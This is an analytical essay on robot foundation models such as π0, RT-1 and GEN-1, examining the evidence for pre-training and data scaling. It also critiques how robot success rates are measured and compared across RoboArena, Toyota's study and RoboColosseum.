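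The benefit of pre-training was clearest when there was little data for the new task. With one hour of demonstrations of putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 performed much better than earlier methods, but with five hours it performed about as well as they did. Pre-training also greatly improved performance on some long, difficult tasks, such as assembling a cardboard box.

Comparisons with earlier methods make the case for pooling data look weaker. The strongest of these methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned only from demonstrations of the task being tested, yet they beat OpenVLA and Octo, two general models pre-trained on Open X-Embodiment. Physical Intelligence also trained OpenVLA on its full collection of robot data, and this version controlled one type of arm worse than a version trained on that arm alone. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time and performs poorly at fast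 control, so the model's design, rather than the data, may explain the result.

It is also unclear how much of π0's head start came from data from other robots. Its pre-training data included the same robots doing other tasks, and the company did not test the two contributions separately. The company's researchers wrote in 2024 that how much positive transfer occurs across robots and tasks was still unknown.

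### Laundry on an unfamiliar arm

Physical Intelligence came closer to an answer with π0.7 in April 2026. The company had many recordings of small, light two-armed robots folding laundry, but none of its pair of UR5e industrial arms doing so. The UR5e arms are longer and heavier, with relatively imprecise grippers. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 successfully folded T-shirts with them in 80% of trials. Ten expert operators used to folding with the small robots managed 80.6% when they tried the UR5e arms for the first time.

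π0.7 was not simply replaying the recordings. Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 brought the larger arms straight down. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than the Kuka experiment, because folding a shirt takes a series of precise grasps.

Still, π0.7's training data included both laundry and the UR5e pair doing other jobs, so only the combination was new. The operators would presumably also have improved after practising on a few more shirts. Across the company's tests, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

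As datasets grow, it also becomes harder to be sure that a task is new. π0.7 could cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps, although the company had not collected demonstrations of that task. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related recordings in a public dataset. The training data therefore covered parts of the task, though the robot still had to combine them.

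### Does more data keep helping?

Google's researchers tried to separate the effects of data quantity and variety by retraining RT-1 on parts of its dataset. In one set of experiments, they kept all the tasks but capped the number of demonstrations for each. In another, they dropped the quarter of tasks with the fewest demonstrations, which removed only 3% of the data.

| Tasks kept | Data kept | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Generalisation overall |
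|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97% | 76% | 73% |
| 100% | 51% | 71% | 52% | 50% |
| 100% | 37% | 55% | 57% | 46% |
| 100% | 22% | 59% | 14% | 29% |
| 75% | 97% | 86% | 67% | 54% |

The last column averages performance on new instructions, with distracting objects and against new backgrounds. Removing a quarter of the tasks lowered this average about as much as removing half the data, so the researchers concluded that variety in the data matters more than quantity.

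The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers are noisy. Cutting the data from 51% to 37% appears to improve performance on new instructions, and cutting it again appears to improve performance on familiar ones. There were only 21 new instructions, so the rise from 52% to 57% is one more success, 12 instead of 11, and the narrower dataset's fall from 76% to 67% is two fewer successes.

π0.7 provides better support for the same idea. Physical Intelligence removed the most varied fifth of its robot data from one copy of the model and a random fifth from another. The copy without the varied data did substantially worse on short tasks it had never trained on, even though both had lost the same amount.

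More data can also make a model worse if much of it is bad. The company trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its laundry recordings, and on all of them. When the recordings were labeled for speed and quality, the model kept improving as worse ones were added, but without the labels the extra data could make it worse.

### Scaling curves

The start-up Generalist has worked with far more data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of physical work. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, roughly the size of π0's in-house dataset. At that pace, it would take about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years of data.

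One of the company's charts plots pre-training computation against the error in predicting the next action on a task left out of the training data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. RT-1-X's trouble with the pooled data may have been an early case of the same problem.

A second chart shows how the error after fine-tuning depends on the amount of pre-training data. Generalist fits it with a power law:

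$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of recorded action sequences in the pre-training data, $L$ is the prediction error on the new task, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted to the measurements. Doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha_D}$. With a hypothetical $\alpha_D$ of 0.1, each doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. The improvement is predictable, but collecting enough data for it can be very expensive.

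The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it also implies that the error approaches zero with enough data. People do the same job in different ways, and no model can always predict which way comes next. The kind of ceiling Brooks expects could appear as a constant added to the right-hand side, and a curve can look like a clean power law over a wide range of data before such a constant becomes visible.

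Generalist also tested whether more pre-training helps robots complete tasks, using real robots and evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. After fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of data for the task, models with more pre-training succeeded more often, so lower error went with higher success, at least on average. But the power law describes only the error, not how much of it a robot can tolerate before it fails at the task.

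Generalist's own comparisons of datasets show why a model with lower prediction error is not always the better one to train further. When the company combined two kinds of data from one supplier, prediction error was about 3% higher than with either kind alone, but a second measure improved. That measure is designed to show whether a model produces one plausible action instead of an average of several. Generalist found that models that did well on both measures tended to respond best to fine-tuning on demonstrations, whereas some with higher prediction error might be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

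Generalist released its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, trained on over half a million hours of data. The company reports average success rates of 19% for a model with no pre-training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These averages match the results for three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each result.

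The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pre-training helps, since the lower score comes from a version of GEN-0 without it. The rise from 64% to 99% can't be attributed to scale alone. GEN-1 had more data and computation, but Generalist also added reinforcement learning, a new form of human guidance and changes to how the model runs.

The source of the data may matter more for Goldberg's argument. The pre-training data for both models comes entirely from people wearing inexpensive recording devices as they work, so the models had to transfer what they learned from human bodies to robotic ones. Such data is cheaper to collect than teleoperation data, and the wearers can feel what they are holding, which most teleoperators cannot. If this approach works as well for other tasks as it did for these three, counting hours of teleoperation will overstate the gap.

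GEN-1.5 was announced about four months later. According to IoT Tech News, its prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pre-training, and over that time the number of training updates needed to adapt it to a new task fell from hundreds to one, using a minute of data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model can also learn a task from a single demonstration with no update, though so far only if the task is simple and short.

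Learning from a single demonstration is a different benefit of scale from a higher success rate, and it resembles the way language models pick up a pattern from an example in the prompt. It is not yet continual learning in Sutton's sense. As eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out, the model's weights do not change when it learns this way, so the new skill does not become a lasting part of the model.

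## How progress is measured

A success rate means little unless the reader also knows the tasks, the setting and the number of trials. RT-1 scored 97% in 2022 and GEN-1 scored 99% in 2026. That small difference doesn't show how much robots improved, because RT-1 was moving snacks around a counter, while GEN-1 was folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners.

### What RT-1's 97% covers

RT-1 earned its 97% on instructions from its training data, in familiar kinds of setting, though the objects' positions and the time of day varied. Brohan and colleagues also ran harder tests:

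| Test | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training data | 208 | 97% |
| New instructions | 21 | 76% |
| Distracting objects on the counter | 30 | 83% |
| New kitchens and counter surfaces | 22 | 59% |

The new instructions used to test RT-1 only recombined verbs and objects from its training data. If the researchers held back "pick up the apple", for example, the training data still included other instructions involving apples.

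The paper's introduction says RT-1 performs over 700 instructions with a 97% success rate, but the 208 trials can't have covered more than 142 different instructions. Knocking objects over and standing them upright also made up a third of the trials, though they account for only 16 of the 744 instructions, about 2%. The average success rate over all 744 might be higher or lower than 97%.

Task counts are hard to compare because one of π0's 68 tasks may contain a dozen of RT-1's 744 instructions. Longer tasks also tend to have lower success rates, because errors compound. If errors are independent, a robot that succeeds at each step 97% of the time completes ten steps in a row with probability $0.97^{10}\approx0.74$. To complete all ten 97% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

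Long tests by Brohan and colleagues provide a rough check on the predicted 74% success rate. They gave the robot 15 requests of about ten steps each, with a language-model planner called SayCan choosing the steps. The planner succeeded on 13 requests, and the robot completed 10. Assuming a bad plan always ruins the task, RT-1 carried out 10 of the 13 good plans, or 77%.

In a second, less familiar kitchen, the robot again completed 10 of 15 tasks, which the researchers found surprising. At the 59% success rate from the tests with new backgrounds, ten independent steps would all succeed only about once in 200 attempts. RT-1's failures probably clustered in particular scenes, so the success rate in one set of scenes can be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

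### Ten trials per task

Black and colleagues tested π0 before any fine-tuning on five tasks from its pre-training data: folding a shirt that began flat, clearing an easy table and a hard one, bagging groceries, and taking toast out of a toaster. Each policy in the comparison attempted each task ten times. π0 did best on all five, with nearly perfect scores on the shirt and the easy table.

These scores include partial credit. For clearing a table, the score is the share of objects that end up in the right bin. A robot that handles each of ten objects correctly 97% of the time would average 97% on this measure but clear the whole table only 74% of the time. Partial credit is still useful because it distinguishes a robot that fails only on the last object from one that never moves.

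Ten attempts leave a lot to chance. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Eight successes in ten give an interval of about 49% to 94%, and eighty in a hundred give 71% to 87%. Comparing two policies is harder still. Two policies that each succeed 65% of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten trials about a quarter of the time.

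The formula applies to trials scored as success or failure, and partial scores usually vary less. It accounts only for chance variation between trials, so running the same five activities a thousand times would not show how well π0 performs on a sixth.

π0's lead over the other models was too large to be mostly luck, but the comparison had another weakness. Physical Intelligence retrained the competing models, OpenVLA and Octo, on its own data. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this was "a very difficult mixture for OpenVLA", given that model's weakness at fast control. They also trained π0 for 700,000 steps, against 160,000 for OpenVLA and 320,000 for Octo. To their credit, they tested a π0 trained for only 160,000 steps, and it still won. The result is good evidence that π0 suits fast, two-armed work better than OpenVLA does, but weaker evidence about how the two would compare on data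 that suited both.

### Toyota's controlled comparison

Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team ran a much stricter test of pre-training in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team pre-trained a generalist policy, which the institute calls a "large behavior model", on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, roughly two thirds of them from Open X-Embodiment, and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. For comparison, the team trained the same network from scratch on each task's demonstrations alone.

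The person judging each trial did not know which policy was running. The policies were run in random order from the same starting arrangement of objects, and evaluators used an image overlaid on the live camera view to restore the scene between attempts. Each policy was tried 50 times per task and condition on real robots and, with a few exceptions, 200 times in simulation. The team chose difficult tasks, aiming for success rates near 50%, because a task that every policy passes can't be used to tell which is better. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the real trials and disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.3% of those rechecked trials.

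The statistical tests limited the risk of finding a false difference on any one task to 5%. Averaged over tasks, the pre-trained and fine-tuned policy beat the one trained from scratch in both simulation and reality. The results for individual tasks were less clear:

| Tasks | Conditions | Tests with a detectable gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| In pre-training data, real robots | Familiar | 2 of 3 |
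| In pre-training data, real robots | Changed | 2 of 5 |
| In pre-training data, simulated | Familiar | 3 of 16 |
| In pre-training data, simulated | Changed | 10 of 16 |
| New and long, real robots | Familiar | 2 of 5 |
| New and long, simulated | Familiar | 3 of 5 |
| New and long, simulated | Changed | 1 of 5 |

Finding no gain in these tests doesn't prove that pre-training had no effect. Even with 50 trials, 25 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 37% to 63%. On the long new tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, success was often too rare to tell the policies apart, but pre-training clearly helped the robot get further through four of the five real-world ones.

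The team estimates that pre-training also cuts the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five. When setting a breakfast table, the pre-trained policy did better with 15% of the task's demonstrations than the one without pre-training did with all of them.

The general policy did much less well without fine-tuning. On tasks from its pre-training data, it roughly matched the single-task policies in simulation and did worse than them on real robots in familiar conditions. Fine-tuning also occasionally made performance worse. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot failed to leave its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

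The simulated tests also show that a high simulation score can depend on how the scene looks. When the team changed the lighting, camera positions, colours and textures, success fell on most tasks, although the job was the same. Simulation could also underestimate performance. Real robots turned a mug upright more often than simulated ones did, apparently because the simulator stopped slow attempts that would have succeeded.

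### RoboArena: letting the evaluators choose

Toyota's researchers chose their own tasks and ran them on their own robots. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities made up the tasks. They all used a Franka arm on a movable table. An evaluator arranged a scene and wrote an instruction, and a server supplied two policies without identifying them. The evaluator ran each policy from nearly the same starting point, scored its progress from 0 to 100, and said which was better.

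After 612 such comparisons, the researchers needed to turn wins and losses into a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With equal abilities, each policy has a 50% chance of winning. An ability gap of 1 gives the better policy a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

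This model ignores the difficulty of the task. If both policies fail at something nearly impossible, the tie says little about which is better, but counting it as half a win each makes them look more alike. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into hidden groups $t$, each with a difficulty $\tau_t$ and a share $\nu_t$ of the comparisons. They also let each policy have particular strengths $\psi$ in each group:

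$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\left[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\right]$$

Each term is the chance that A solves the task and B does not. Suppose A has ability 1, B has ability 0 and neither has special strengths. On a task of difficulty 0, A alone succeeds 37% of the time and B alone 13%. On a task of difficulty 5, the figures are 1.8% and 0.7%. In both cases A wins about 73% of the comparisons in which only one of them succeeds, but the hard task produces such a result only once in 40 attempts.

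With the default 60 groups and seven policies, the correction leaves the model with roughly 550 adjustable numbers to fit to 612 comparisons, so the model depends heavily on penalties that keep those numbers small.

To check RoboArena's ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 trials in all. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from this full set of trials more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. However, the full set used RoboArena's own tasks, which gave its method an advantage.

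The strongest of the seven policies was a version of π0 that writes its actions as compressed FAST tokens. Token-based policies generally beat those using flow matching, largely because they followed instructions more precisely, but a policy using simple bins, as RT-1 does, did badly at nearly everything. All seven were built on π0 or on PaliGemma, the VLM inside it, so the comparison covers only one family of models. The policies handled new lighting and backgrounds well but often failed with tools, cloth and instructions of several steps, and the strongest one moved even when an evaluator told it to do nothing.

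### RoboColosseum: 124 sites and four kinds of robot

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to more places and more robots. In September and October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Each comparison had its own task, so the project counts 5,699 tasks, another number that can't usefully be compared with RT-1's 744.

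The study's Open Track allowed no training on the specific task. It compared five VLAs, including π0.5, with three general AI agents: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. The agents received camera images and joint readings and replied with a target position for the joints, up to 30 times per trial. They had no fine-tuning or demonstrations.

In 901 direct comparisons between an agent and a VLA, the agent made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and the two tied in 242. On average, Claude made 12 percentage points more progress than its VLA opponents and GPT-6 Astra made 11 points more, while Grok made 7.5 points less. General models can evidently work out some useful arm movements without robot-specific fine-tuning, which RT-2's results gave little reason to expect.

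None of the systems succeeded in more than 13% of its trials in any category of task, from picking things up to using tools. Across all systems, the success rate was 31% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

MolmoAct2 had the best estimated score among the VLAs in all six categories. Several people, including Jiafei Duan and Dieter Fox, co-wrote the study and also helped build MolmoAct2, and the VLAs' training data for two of the robots came from the MolmoAct2 project. Blind judging protects against favouritism in scoring, but MolmoAct2 could still have had an advantage from familiar data.

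In the Fine-tune Track, each VLA instead received 100 demonstrations per task, recorded on the same robot and at the same place as the test. With five tasks per robot and 25 trials per task, the average success rates were:

| Policy | SO-101 (low-cost arm) | Franka arm | YAM (two arms) | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
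| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

A few of these averages count trials that were never run as failures. On one YAM task, for example, operators stopped LingBot after a single trial for safety reasons, and the other 24 were scored as failures.

Nguyen and colleagues use Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agree across robots. W is 1 if every robot produces the same order. Using average progress, they find a W of 0.24 and call the agreement weak, but four unrelated rankings would average 0.25 by chance. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, on which every policy failed. Without it, the published scores give a W of 0.51, compared with 0.33 expected by chance, though five policies are too few to rule out luck.

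The humanoid's progress scores need particular care because they include points for basic movements. On four of its five tasks, one of the five to seven points is for walking forward, and on the fifth, hanging up keys, one is for squatting. A robot that earned only these points would average 18%. Two of the five policies averaged less than that, and the best averaged 23%.

Success in one track was also a poor predictor of success in the other. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning. The tracks used different tasks and different starting versions of the models, so the reversal can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. But the Open Track ranking would have misled anyone choosing a model to fine-tune.

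Even thousands of trials did not settle every ranking. When the researchers split the sites into two random halves, both halves favored the same model in about 85% of pairs for the Franka and YAM robots, but in only 59% for the SO-101, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### How 99% and 13% can both be true

GEN-1's 99% success rate comes from three tasks that Generalist chose and trained it to do. RoboColosseum's 13% is the highest success rate any system achieved in any category of unfamiliar task, in places the systems had not trained for. π0.5 succeeded 94% of the time on the two-armed robot after training on each task, but no more than 13% of the time in any category of the Open Track.

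The choice of task matters just as much, because a company could truthfully report a 100% success rate by publishing only its best task. After fine-tuning on the Franka arm, LingBot opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never got a marker into a pen holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in the holder 88% of the time.

Neither RoboArena nor RoboColosseum tested GEN-1, so their results neither support nor contradict its 99% success rate. A rate that high also takes many trials to establish. Getting 99 successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as 95%, which would mean five times as many failures. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row.

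For a customer who only wants phones packed, a robot that succeeds at that job 99% of the time is more useful than one with modest ability at a thousand others. But at that success rate, a robot packing 500 phones a day would still fail about five times, and someone would have to be there to correct the failures.
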